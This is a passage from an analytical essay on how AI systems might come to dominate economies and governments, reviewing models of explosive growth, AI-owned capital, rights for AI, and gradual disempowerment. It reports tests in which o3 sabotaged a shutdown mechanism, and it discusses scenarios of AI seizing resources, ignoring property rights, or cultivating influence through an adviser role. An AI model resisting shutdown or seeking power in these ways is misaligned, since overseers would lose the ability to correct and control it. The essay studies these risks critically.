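This argument is about what explosive growth requires, not whether a takeover will happen. A society could keep people in charge and accept growth of 1.75%. Growiec and Prettner doubt that it would, because of competition. A firm that lets AI decide can cut costs and win customers, so rivals that want to keep some human discretion may have to give it up. They think the pressure may be strongest in armies, which already use AI to identify targets and steer drones. If one country held back, someone else could still take the opportunity.

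In his lectures, Growiec calls this pressure "Moloch", a nickname for a competitive trap that leaves everyone worse off. He adds that the largest gains come when a process becomes fully automated. The bank, for example, gained little from its fast software until the officer stopped signing. If high-level decisions are the last human step in many processes, the gain from removing people is largest where their judgement matters most.

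However, the third step has a gap. Growiec and Prettner note that full automation of either production or research is enough for explosive growth. Suppose AI runs all research while people still run firms, ministries and armies. New knowledge, A, makes both human thinking and software more productive, so output could explode with those people still in place. In the model, explosive growth would then require AI to make the decisions inside research, but not to govern or command armies. Leaders might still feel pressure to delegate in such a fast-changing world, but that argument rests on competition and does not follow from the production function.

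### Would one AI dominate?

Copying is also why Growiec and Prettner expect power to concentrate in a single AI. Unlike a brilliant general, who can be in only one place at a time, a program can run on every available computer, with copies and subroutines all working for the same system. Better systems could also gain more computing power and use it to improve themselves, widening their lead.

Easy copying alone would not let one AI pull ahead, since every rival can copy its own software too. A leader pulls away only if its advantage keeps growing, but Growiec and colleagues assume that algorithmic skill has an upper limit, set by the best possible program for each task. Followers can catch up near that limit. Copies also need computers to run on, so to run on all the world's hardware, one AI would have to buy its rivals' machines, break into them or take them by force. The basic framework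 also leaves out intellectual property and other legal barriers to the spread of software.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* reaches a milder conclusion from the same property of software. It predicts that cheap copying and high training costs will produce markets in which a few firms take most of the business. That would concentrate wealth and power in those firms, but people could still own and direct them.

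### Making decisions and holding authority

AI domination requires both that AI makes the important decisions and that people cannot take those decisions back. The four steps do not show that people would be unable to take them back, even if explosive growth requires AI to make them.

Suppose an AI system routes 10,000 containers a day for a shipping company. An owner who spent one minute approving each route would need 167 hours to approve a single day's routes. An owner who set the company's goals, read a monthly report and kept the power to dismiss the AI would need only a few hours a month. Approving each route is a bottleneck because it takes more time as the business grows, whereas setting goals and revoking authority need not.

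*Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes the economist Pascual Restrepo's distinction between bottleneck work, which has to expand for growth to continue, and supplementary work, which does not. Growiec and Prettner treat all high-level decisions as bottleneck work. If setting goals and revoking authority are supplementary, people could keep doing both without preventing explosive growth.

Firms may profit from leaving decisions to people, even when an AI makes more accurate predictions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites a finding by Athey and colleagues (2020) that workers have less reason to gather useful information when an AI has formal authority over the decision. Leaving decisions to people has this advantage only as long as they can find out things the AI cannot.

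The shipping owner's authority also depends on noticing when something has gone wrong. In an economy growing 30% a year, the business might change beyond recognition between yearly reviews. The owner also needs the AI to obey. In 2025 tests by Schlatter and colleagues, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* recounts, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the mechanism in 7 of 100.

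In most markets, a company that sometimes intervenes in its AI's decisions can survive for decades alongside a somewhat larger rival that never does, though a defender of the growth argument can reply that the rival will win. The rival's advantage depends on how much intervention slows growth. Suppose one company pauses its AI for review one day in every 30 and therefore grows 29% a year, compounded continuously, while a rival that never pauses grows 30%. The rival is 11% larger after ten years and 65% larger after 50. That lead might be decisive in a war, or in a market where the largest firm takes everything.

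The reply also assumes that reviews catch nothing valuable. If the rival's AI made one mistake during those 50 years that was ruinous and that a review would have caught, the cautious company would do better. The reply further assumes that no law or treaty makes every competitor pause. Growiec and Prettner see no credible way to coordinate such a pause, and they think rules in the United States alone would fail if China and others did not cooperate.

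A company in a competitive market loses little by keeping the right to overrule its AI, and more by using it. But keeping that right effective can be expensive, because the company has to employ people who understand the business well enough to run it without the AI. A company under pressure to cut costs might dismiss those people first, and it would then be unable to use its veto effectively.

### When checking costs more than acting

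*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, published in February 2026, models an economy in which AI makes tasks cheap to carry out, but people still need time and experience to check the results. As the gap between the cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it widens, firms have a growing incentive to use AI without checking its work.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c_A | Cost of getting AI to do a task |
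| c_H | Cost of getting a person to check the result |
| m_A | Share of tasks that AI can do for less than a human wage |
| m_H | Share of tasks that people can check within the available budget |
| Δm = m_A − m_H | The "measurability gap" between what AI can do and what people can afford to check |
| s_v | Share of tasks that AI can do cheaply and people can also afford to check |
| L_a | Amount of AI labour |
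| τ | Alignment with human intentions, from 0 to 1 |
| X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a | Unchecked AI work that departs from what people wanted |

More computing power and knowledge reduce c_A. The cost of checking is harder to reduce:

c_H = w × t_fb / S_nm

Here w is an expert's pay, t_fb is the time before a mistake becomes visible, and S_nm is the expert's accumulated experience. A programmer may see a coding error within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was worth backing.

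An invented example shows why a firm might skip checking AI's work. A person can do a task reliably for $100. AI can do it for $1, but has a 1% chance of causing $20,000 of damage, of which the firm would pay $2,000. A check that catches every failure costs $150.

| Method | Expected cost to the firm | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| A person does the task | $100 | $100 |
| AI does it and a person checks | $151 | $151 |
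| AI does it and nobody checks | $21 | $201 |

The firm chooses unchecked AI, the worst choice for society, because other people bear most of the damage. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, it would give the task to a person. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* therefore recommends liability rules that make firms bear these risks.

People's ability to check AI work can also decline over time. Junior staff learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, so firms that automate this work train fewer future experts. The paper calls this the "Missing Junior Loop" and cites Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI. When experienced staff correct an AI system, they produce training data that helps it replace them. Firms could use a second AI to check the first, but it may miss the same mistakes if it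 learned from similar data.

Suppose AI can do every task more cheaply than people, people can afford to check 60% of tasks, and τ is 0.9. With 1,000 units of AI labour, X_A is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 40. If AI labour grows tenfold while the share people can afford to check falls to 40% and τ falls to 0.8, X_A rises to 0.2 × 0.6 × 10,000, or 1,200, which is 30 times as much.

In the model, X_A uses up resources that people could otherwise consume or invest. It can still look useful, as when software passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw. The result is the Hollow Economy, where people lose real benefits as well as control.

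Some of the equations imply a less pessimistic outcome than this description. Because s_v is a share of tasks, checked AI labour would grow as fast as AI labour as a whole if s_v stayed at 60%. The paper says that society's capacity for checking strictly caps the value people get from AI, but this holds only if s_v falls as AI spreads, so the argument depends on the loss of human expertise. The formula for X_A can also overstate the problem. If AI could do only half of all tasks cheaply and people checked every one of them, s_v would be 0.5, and the formula would still count half of AI labour as unchecked.

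*Some Simple Economics of AGI* identifies three forces that could prevent a Hollow Economy. The first is observability, meaning tools that turn an AI system's behaviour into signals an expert can quickly assess. If such tools cut the cost of a check in the example from $150 to $10, checked AI would cost $11 and the firm would choose it without any change in the law. The second is accelerated mastery, which would raise S_nm by using AI simulations to give people the practice they no longer get from junior jobs. The third is graceful degradation, which means designing AI systems to act cautiously when human oversight weakens. This would limit the damage but, unlike the other two, would not help people regain control.

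A Hollow Economy comes under AI domination only if AI systems keep making the important decisions and people no longer have the expertise to take those decisions back. That could happen without explosive growth in real living standards.

The verification model and the growth model imply different effects from removing people from decisions. In Growiec and Prettner's model, human decisions cause delays, so removing them increases growth. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, human checking helps make output useful, so removing it may raise only measured output. The effect could vary by task. Little is lost when engineers stop inspecting a chip design if an automatic test can detect every fault in it. But faults in a school curriculum might take 20 years to appear, and a great deal could be lost before anyone noticed.

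## What happens when AI systems own capital

A firm that lets an AI system make its decisions still keeps the profits. If AI systems could keep what they earn, they could buy computers, robots and land, and might come to own most of an economy without breaking any law. Whether that would amount to AI domination depends on what ownership still lets people do.

### Five regimes

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, published in September 2026, Growiec, Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka describe five regimes, ordered by how much AI can do and how much it controls. They track ownership with two fractions. ζ_AI is the fraction of income from AI services that goes to outsiders, and ζ_K is the fraction of physical capital, including computers and robots, that outsiders own. The outsiders may be foreign investors or autonomous AI systems. They note that the effect on inequality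 within the country is the same in both cases. But the difference between human investors and AI systems matters a lot for the question of who governs.

| Regime | Long-run income shares | Who administers AI's earnings | Who owns the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Capital and human work each keep a stable share; AI software's share falls to 0 | Companies that people own (ζ_AI = 0) | People (ζ_K = 0) |
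| Partial automation | The same, after a longer period of high AI earnings | Companies that people own (ζ_AI = 0) | People (ζ_K = 0) |
| Full automation under human owners | Capital 100%, human work 0, AI software 0 | Companies that people own (ζ_AI = 0) | People (ζ_K = 0) |
| Human-AI dual economy | Capital 100%, with a growing part going to AI | AI (ζ_AI approaches 1) | People and AI (ζ_K rises towards 1) |
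| Economy run by AI alone | AI decides what people receive, possibly nothing | AI (ζ_AI = 1) | AI (ζ_K = 1) |

Most economic forecasts of AI stop at the third row or earlier and credit all AI income to people.

Human thinking keeps its share of income as long as it is a bottleneck, but full automation makes hardware the bottleneck. Suppose hardware and instructions have equal weights in the standard production formula and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and each earns what it contributes to output. With 1 unit of hardware and 100 units of instructions, hardware earns 99% of income.

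AI software therefore ends up with almost none of the income in any of the first three regimes, although its share may rise sharply for a while before hardware runs short. If an AI system kept only its earnings from software, its share of the economy would shrink. To stay rich, it would have to use its early earnings to buy hardware, which is why ζ_K matters more than ζ_AI in the long run.

A dual economy could begin in several ways. Managers might give an AI system authority over its earnings, or the system might take that authority by force. It might hold property as a legal person, sign agreements on behalf of its parent company, act through human front men, or operate illegally. The dual economy could then give way to one run by AI alone if humans and AI came into conflict over energy, land or minerals, or if a sufficiently capable AI ignored human property rights. Growiec, Prettner and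 Szkróbka do not analyse taxes or benefits in the AI-only economy because no human government could enforce them.

### How 1% becomes 99%

Suppose AI systems own 1% of all capital. Their holdings grow 20% a year and human-owned capital grows 2% a year, both compounded continuously. After t years, the ratio of AI-owned to human-owned capital is:

(1/99) × e^(0.18t)

The ratio reaches 1 after about 26 years, when AI systems own half of all capital. It reaches 99 after about 51 years, when they own 99%.

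| Year | Human-owned capital | AI-owned capital | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 121 | 7 | 6% |
| 20 | 148 | 55 | 27% |
| 26 | 167 | 181 | 52% |
| 40 | 220 | 2,981 | 93% |
| 51 | 275 | 26,903 | 99% |

This happens without theft or violence, and people's own capital nearly triples. After ten years, AI systems still own so little that a government might see no reason to act. Inequality among people could even fall, because they would live mainly on their own work and a modest stock of machines, while the boom happened in the part of the economy that AI systems own.

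The growth rates are invented, though 20% is the low end of what Growiec and Prettner expect from a fully automated economy. Only the gap between the two rates affects the timing. If AI-owned capital grew 7% a year instead of 20%, AI systems would need 92 years to own half of all capital.

Human-owned capital might not grow so slowly, because people might buy shares in the fast-growing part of the economy. Suppose both sides earned 20% a year, AI systems reinvested everything, and people spent 3% of their wealth each year. AI systems would need about 153 years to own half of all capital. They would come to own most of a dual economy within a lifetime only if people were shut out of the best investments or spent most of what they earned from them.

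Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay, which *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites repeatedly, that the prospect of high returns gives people who own capital reason for optimism. In their account, as AI improves, the inputs it needs, such as computers and robots, become more productive and earn a larger share of income, so their owners gain even as wages become less important.

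Few people own much of this capital. Trammell and Patel give Gini coefficients for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. A coefficient of 0 means that everyone has the same amount, and 1 means that one person has everything. They argue that if automation is widespread, taxing capital may be the only way to reduce inequality, and that governments would have to cooperate because capital can move abroad.

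A tax could also stop AI's share from rising. Suppose AI systems already own half of all capital in the example, and a government taxes their holdings at 9% a year and invests the revenue on behalf of its citizens. AI-owned and human-owned capital then both grow 11% a year, so AI's share stays at half. This economy would not be under AI domination, because people would still decide how much AI systems could keep. AI systems that owned only 10% of capital might dominate an economy if they also ran the tax office and would not give it back. The tax also requires a government that wants to collect it for its citizens, which is less certain once the state no longer needs them as taxpayers.

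### Competition for scarce resources

In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, the economist Anton Korinek (2019) models people and machines as rivals for resources. Both absorb resources to maintain themselves, supply work, and become more or less numerous depending on the resources they get. The model treats people's consumption and firms' investment in machines as the same activity. An agent in this framework must show goal-directed behaviour but need not be conscious.

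By this accounting, people absorbed 68% of American output in mid-2018 and machines absorbed 18%. Government spending, which Korinek counts as shared, made up another 17%. The figures add up to more than 100% because the country imported more than it exported. Korinek thinks the machine figure is much too low because firms record most AI spending as a running cost. But the figure also includes new houses, which serve people, so it is a poor measure of what AI absorbs.

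Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, puts the rivalry into an equation:

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

Y is output and T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, A_h and A_m are their productivities, and α is the fixed resource's share of income. Each year, a person needs s_h units of output to survive and raise a replacement, and a machine needs s_m units for upkeep and replacement.

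People and machines are perfect substitutes at work here, so no employer will pay a person more than it costs to have machines do the same job. Machines multiply until one more would produce only its own upkeep. If people own all the land, their wage at that point is:

human wage = s_m × A_h / A_m

Suppose a machine costs 10 units a year to maintain and does the work of one person, and a person needs 5 to live. The wage is then 10, which is enough to live on. If engineers improve the machine until it does the work of four people for the same upkeep, the wage falls to 2.5, half of what a person needs.

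People could still live well on rent from the land. Korinek finds that once machines are productive enough, the economy can support more people with machines than without them, provided that people collect all the rent. That outcome could mean that people own everything, including the machines, or that the machines are "emancipated but broke", legally free but earning only their upkeep. Freeing AI systems therefore doesn't make people worse off in this model, but people lose when AI systems acquire the land, because the rent then pays for more machines.

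Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, describe how this might unfold and compare it to the theory of Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population growth keeps most people close to subsistence. In this scenario, AI systems at first mostly need things that people hardly consume, such as silicon, and trade with them makes people richer, which looks to people like an ordinary productivity boom. As AI systems multiply, they bid up the price of land and energy, and people who live on wages can afford less and less. AI systems have the advantage because the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years, while a person still needs about as much food and space as before.

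Human numbers then decline, though not necessarily through famine. Korinek and Stiglitz think the population would fall if many couples decided they couldn't afford to give two children the space and education they wanted for them. The same race could occur if the richest people used technology to enhance their own intelligence until they were effectively a separate species. In that case an elite would rule rather than AI, unless the enhancements were making the decisions.

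In Korinek's model, if machine productivity keeps growing, both the value of human work and the number of people fall towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- AI systems have no property rights, so people keep all the rent.
- AI systems have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into what people consume.
- Human work is essential for producing something that AI systems need.

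Transformative AI would rule out the last condition almost by definition. The condition about fixed resources might hold for a while. Korinek and Stiglitz note that people use only about 0.1% of the energy that the Earth receives from the sun, so energy use could grow a thousandfold before sunlight ran short. At 20% growth a year, however, that would take only 35 years. Trammell and Patel observe that natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and that this share has been fairly flat and may take a long time to rise much. So the scarcity that drives the Malthusian result is not yet visible in the data, and people would have some time to decide who may own land.

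### Would property rights hold?

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest protecting people with a "reservation". People already own most of the land and other fixed resources. If the law forbade them to sell these to AI systems, they could keep using them however high the price rose. A ban would be necessary because AI systems might outbid any human buyer, and because people may be too impatient to turn down the money. Energy is used up, so people would need a permanent right to a certain amount each year. Alternatively, they could receive an income that rose with resource prices.

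All this assumes that AI systems would respect the law, as Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge in a footnote. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, distinguishes two ways AI systems could gain resources. Within the property system, they could accumulate wealth by being more productive or more patient than people. Outside it, they could outwit people or use force. Computer viruses already take resources without paying for them. A reservation that protects people from being outbid would not stop AI systems from taking resources illegally.

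Korinek and Stiglitz think people could keep control of AI systems that are only somewhat more intelligent than they are, because property owners have not always been the cleverest members of society and people could threaten to switch off the computers. If the gap in intelligence is large enough, they expect people to be no more able to enforce their rights than a two-year-old is against adults.

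A two-year-old can inherit a house and keep it because trustees and courts protect the child's property, and the adults who run them have their own reasons to want inheritance law to work. Human property might survive in the same way if powerful AI systems relied on the same property law in their dealings with each other. But the systems could instead agree on a law that protected only themselves, and people would be unable to stop them.

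The AI researcher Beren Millidge objects to optimism about capital, arguing that ownership does not secure power. A share in a company is a claim that depends on others honouring it. If AI systems manage the company, keep the register of owners and staff the courts, a shareholder's vote has an effect only if those systems act on it. A society could then be under AI domination even if ζ_K were zero and every robot on Earth belonged to some person on paper. Korinek sees an early version of the problem in large technology companies, which accumulate wealth while their shareholders have very limited control.

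*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "A-corp", a company that people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The human owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the law would recognise only actions that carried it. Courts could then trace each action to a human owner, who might be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. An economist would count the company's computers as human-owned, even though AI decided how to use them. The owner would have real control only if they could revoke the certificate and find another manager able to run the company.

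AI systems could own property without ruling anyone. Foreign companies and immigrants can own property and enforce contracts in the United States without being able to vote in most elections. A wealthy AI system with no vote, no army and no control over the courts would be in a similar position, unless it used its money to gain political or military power.

### A game in which trade replaces war

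Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that letting AI systems own property would make people safer. Peter Salib is a legal scholar and Simon Goldstein a philosopher. They start from today's law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the developer's, the developer will want to retrain or delete it, and the system has a reason to prevent that. They represent the conflict as a game with these payoffs:

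| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | People 1,000, AI 1,000 | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People do not attack** | People 0, AI 5,000 | People 3,000, AI 3,000 |

For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely, and for the AI it means permanently stopping people from pursuing their goals. The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get a payoff of 1,000 each, although peace would give each of them 3,000.

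The two sides cannot solve this problem by signing a peace treaty, because no court would be left to punish the attacker after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that giving AI a right not to be switched off would work by itself. People would lose roughly as much by honouring that right as the AI would gain, so the AI would have little reason to trust them to keep honouring it as its capabilities grew.

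One proposal would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. In the proposal's model, each trade earns each side 3 points, and trading can continue until one side attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001 points, slightly more than the 5,000 it could have gained by a surprise attack.

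Peace becomes a stable outcome in this game, but it isn't the only one. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because its payoff is 1,000 rather than 0. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and argue that legal rights for AIs would help by signalling that people intend to trade.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives less weight to later gains, and write that including it would generally just increase the number of trades required. That is true only if the discount is small. If each trade counts 1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 300 points, and attacking remains the better choice. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, the discount has to be below 0.06% per trade. At a discount of 5% a year, daily trades would meet this condition but yearly trades would not. They call their numbers schematic, so in practice the choice depends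 on how much the AI could gain from trade each year compared with what it could seize.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But neither case involved a side that could do everything the other did at lower cost.

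People would still need something to sell if AI systems were better at every job. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could sell their labor because of comparative advantage, the principle that a busy lawyer gains by paying an accountant to prepare her tax return even if she could do it faster herself. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and that never has enough computer chips. It might hire people to maintain its servers, because using chips to control repair robots would leave fewer for finding primes.

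This works if the AI is short of something that people do not use, such as specialised chips. If it is short of energy, each worker uses energy that the AI needs, and Salib and Goldstein conclude that the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. Their argument therefore depends on the same condition as Korinek's, that people and AI systems do not need the same scarce resources.

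Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a living wage. In *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, a 2022 interview published by the American think tank AEI, Korinek said that both sides can benefit from trade even if one earns too little to live on.

### Peace with a shrinking share

Property rights might also let AI systems become rich enough to dominate people. When *AI Rights for Human Safety* appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether capable AI systems with such rights would soon own everything. The reply pointed to tasks where people might keep an advantage, and to cost disease, the tendency of spending to shift towards sectors where productivity grows slowly. For example, manufacturing became far more productive in the twentieth century, and its share of the economy shrank. If human services behaved like the slow-growing sectors, people could keep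 a large share of income. This is a reason to expect wages to last, but AI systems could still buy up land and machines.

Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems with property rights could amass wealth and power, but argue that an AI that could win a war might still gain more from peace. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40% from fighting. Each would therefore prefer any peaceful split that gave it more than that.

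The same arithmetic is much less favourable to people once AI is stronger. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning, it can expect about 79% of all resources from a war and will accept no less in peace, so people can keep at most about 21%. If the war would also destroy only 1% of resources, people can keep at most 2%. Peace is still possible in both cases, but a peaceful economy could look like year 51 of the dual-economy example, with AI owning nearly everything.

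Salib and Goldstein would have the law recognise an AI system's property and contracts only as long as it did not use its wealth to become more dangerous to people. They also oppose giving AI systems rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. These limits would probably also slow the growth of AI-owned capital. People could enforce them only if they could still cancel an AI system's rights after it had become rich. Salib and Goldstein concede that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate.

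## Gradual loss of human influence without a seizure of power

In Salib and Goldstein's game, people and AI systems each decide whether to attack. People could also lose control without an attack, and without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen through many separate decisions to use AI because it does a job better or more cheaply. Human influence over the economy, the state and culture would shrink until people could no longer regain it.

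### Institutions that need people

The argument starts with why large institutions serve people as well as they do. People steer them openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than open steering, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

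Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Farmers, shippers and cafés supply coffee because people want it and can pay, and most people can pay because they work. If AI does the work, workers have less to spend and firms have less reason to make what workers want.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that depends on skilled workers has a reason to fund schools, and a ruler who mistreats the population risks an army that refuses orders. AI could supply the revenue, administration and military force instead.

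Culture has depended on people to pass it on. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat ideas, a harmful one could keep spreading no matter how badly its human followers fared. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

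Firms and governments would adopt AI mainly because their competitors do, but expectations could speed up adoption. A student who expects AI to do all translation in five years will not train as a translator, and the resulting shortage gives agencies another reason to use AI.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking say in what happens. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art and reach more people than ever but have little influence in the states around them.

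### From lost wages to lost political weight

When people lose influence in one system, they can become weaker in another. For example, a hypothetical country taxes wages at 30% and all other income at 20%. AI then triples the country's output and replaces most of its workers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Income from capital and AI | 40 | 285 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 4.5 |
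| Tax from other income | 8 | 57 |
| Wage tax as a share of revenue | 69% | 7% |

The government's revenue more than doubles, but the share of it that a general strike would threaten falls from over two-thirds to 7%. Before the change, a strike would also have threatened most of production.

Suppose the government now pays each citizen 40 units a year. Workers used to keep 42 units after tax and now have 50.5, so they are better off. But about 80% of their income comes from a government that hardly needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", meaning that redistribution solves the economic problem by making people dependent on the state just as it stops needing them.

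Politics could then make the economic problem worse. Companies that earn most of the 285 units can spend some of that income on lobbying for lower taxes and persuading the public that low taxes are fair, as the tobacco industry spent decades influencing laws and attitudes to smoking. A government that loses little when citizens are angry can also restrict their rights more easily, especially if AI surveillance lets it stop protests before they grow.

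The decline might begin with culture rather than wages. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it does, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. The paper claims in support that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions across whole societies, but it cites only a single 2014 reference, which is thin evidence for effects that large. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests a more modest mechanism. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even when the teams' output departs from human values, so a growing share of important work would depart from those values too.

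Ordinary citizens have lost most of their influence by the end of this chain, but AI domination also requires those in power to lose theirs. If ministers and company owners can still overrule AI systems, the result is rule by a few people. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. That could leave the rulers as dependent as everyone else. This part of the argument is less certain, because a small ruling group would have the motive and the money to keep people who could run things without AI.

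### What oil states show

The main historical evidence for the chain comes from rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite research that such states depend less on their populations. People who pay no tax participate less in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

Rich oil states complicate the comparison. Kuwait and Qatar do not tax their citizens' wages, yet they provide free schooling and health care and give many citizens government jobs. A government can evidently look after people whose taxes it does not need. But those citizens cannot replace their rulers. When Kuwait's emir dissolved the elected parliament in 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution, voters had no way to reverse the decision. The Gulf monarchies therefore support the prediction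 that people will lose influence, but are evidence against the claim that they will end up poor.

Norway fits the argument less well, because it has enormous oil revenue and its voters still change the government. It was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it puts its oil income in a fund that parliament controls. Many rich countries would start receiving AI revenue with institutions more like Norway's than Kuwait's. But Norway kept taxing wages heavily, and most of its people still work, so its experience is not evidence of how a democracy would fare once wages had nearly vanished.

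Oil replaces citizens only as a source of money. A Gulf ruler still needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, and one who cut off benefits would risk a revolt that the soldiers might join. AI could remove that risk as well, so the danger may be greater than the comparison with oil states suggests. However, foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and Kuwait and have almost no political voice, so being needed for work gives people little power without legal rights. Laws on who may vote and organise therefore probably matter more than the argument implies, and the need for labour probably matters less.

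### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks, which involve an abrupt catastrophe, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms gradually weaken a society's ability to cope until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Its main scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. For example, a country might survive a cyberattack on its power grid today, but not after ten years in which forged videos had destroyed trust in official warnings and mass unemployment had emptied the treasury.

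Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment are both slow, but they end differently. After a collapse, perhaps nobody is in charge, including AI, so accumulative risk need not lead to AI domination. Gradual disempowerment needs no trigger, and public services such as trains may run better than ever while it happens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) merges the two. It defines gradual loss of control by the critical event at the end but illustrates it with people who lose their jobs and can no longer afford to live. Growing fragility would be a warning sign of accumulative risk but could be entirely absent from gradual disempowerment.

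### Equations for lost capacity

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (March 2026), Sahoo tries to calculate how quickly institutions would lose the ability to govern without AI. Sahoo argues that when AI systems select news for engagement, sudden crises become more visible than slow dangers, so governments spend on emergencies and neglect prevention. In this account, human deliberation then starts to look too slow, officials delegate more decisions to AI, and the experts who could have questioned those decisions leave.

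In the model, human capacity changes each year as follows:

C_{t+1} = C_t × (1 − δD_t − αU_t)

C is an institution's capacity to contest and change what AI recommends. D is the share of decisions it delegates to AI without human deliberation, and δ is the rate at which delegation erodes capacity. U is shorthand for Sahoo's condition and equals 1 when capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise, and α is the loss from disuse. Delegation rises when AI amplifies alarming news. It also rises when human capacity falls, which erodes capacity further.

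Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, based on studies of outsourcing, privatisation and forgotten skills. An institution that delegates everything and never uses its own judgement therefore loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year and has about 16% left after ten years.

| Case | Years until the loss is irreversible |
|---|---|
| Slow erosion (δ = 0.03, α = 0.02) | 40–50 |
| Baseline | 15–20 |
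| Fast erosion (δ = α = 0.15) | 8–12 |
| Baseline, plus formal ways to contest AI decisions and rules that direct attention to high-impact problems | 25–35 |
| Baseline, plus protected budgets for prevention | about 38 |

In Sahoo's simulations, only a complete redesign of government leads to recovery. The redesign would require protected budgets, human deliberation on major decisions, standing forums where people debate their values, and barriers that keep economic power from turning into political influence.

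All three erosion scenarios reach a point of no return, which Sahoo takes as evidence that the result does not depend on the chosen numbers. But the equation's multiplier is never above 1, so capacity can never rise, and changing δ and α alters only how fast it declines. If institutions also rebuilt 5% of their missing capacity each year, capacity under full delegation would settle at about 23% of its original level instead of falling to zero. If they rebuilt 20% a year, it would settle at about 54%. Sahoo argues that institutions would not pay for this because the funding would have to compete with crisis spending and with ever better AI. That may be true, but it is a political assumption rather than a result of the model.

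The historical test is also weak. US federal spending that Sahoo classifies as prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and never recovered after the financial crisis. AI could have had little to do with most of that fall. Sahoo also puts prevention at about 86% of all federal spending in 2007, which cannot be right because the government spent well over $2 trillion that year.

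*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person and an AI adviser. With probability ε the person does what the adviser recommends, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Using the advice raises ε, and not using it lowers ε. An adviser that wanted power could therefore give good advice now to gain more influence later. The model makes people more passive than they are because it leaves out those who use advice to form their own plans, such as a driver who hears an odd instruction to turn, guesses that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. A person in the model can reduce the adviser's influence by ignoring it for a while, but a ministry that has dismissed its experts may be unable to do so.

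### Would people let it happen?

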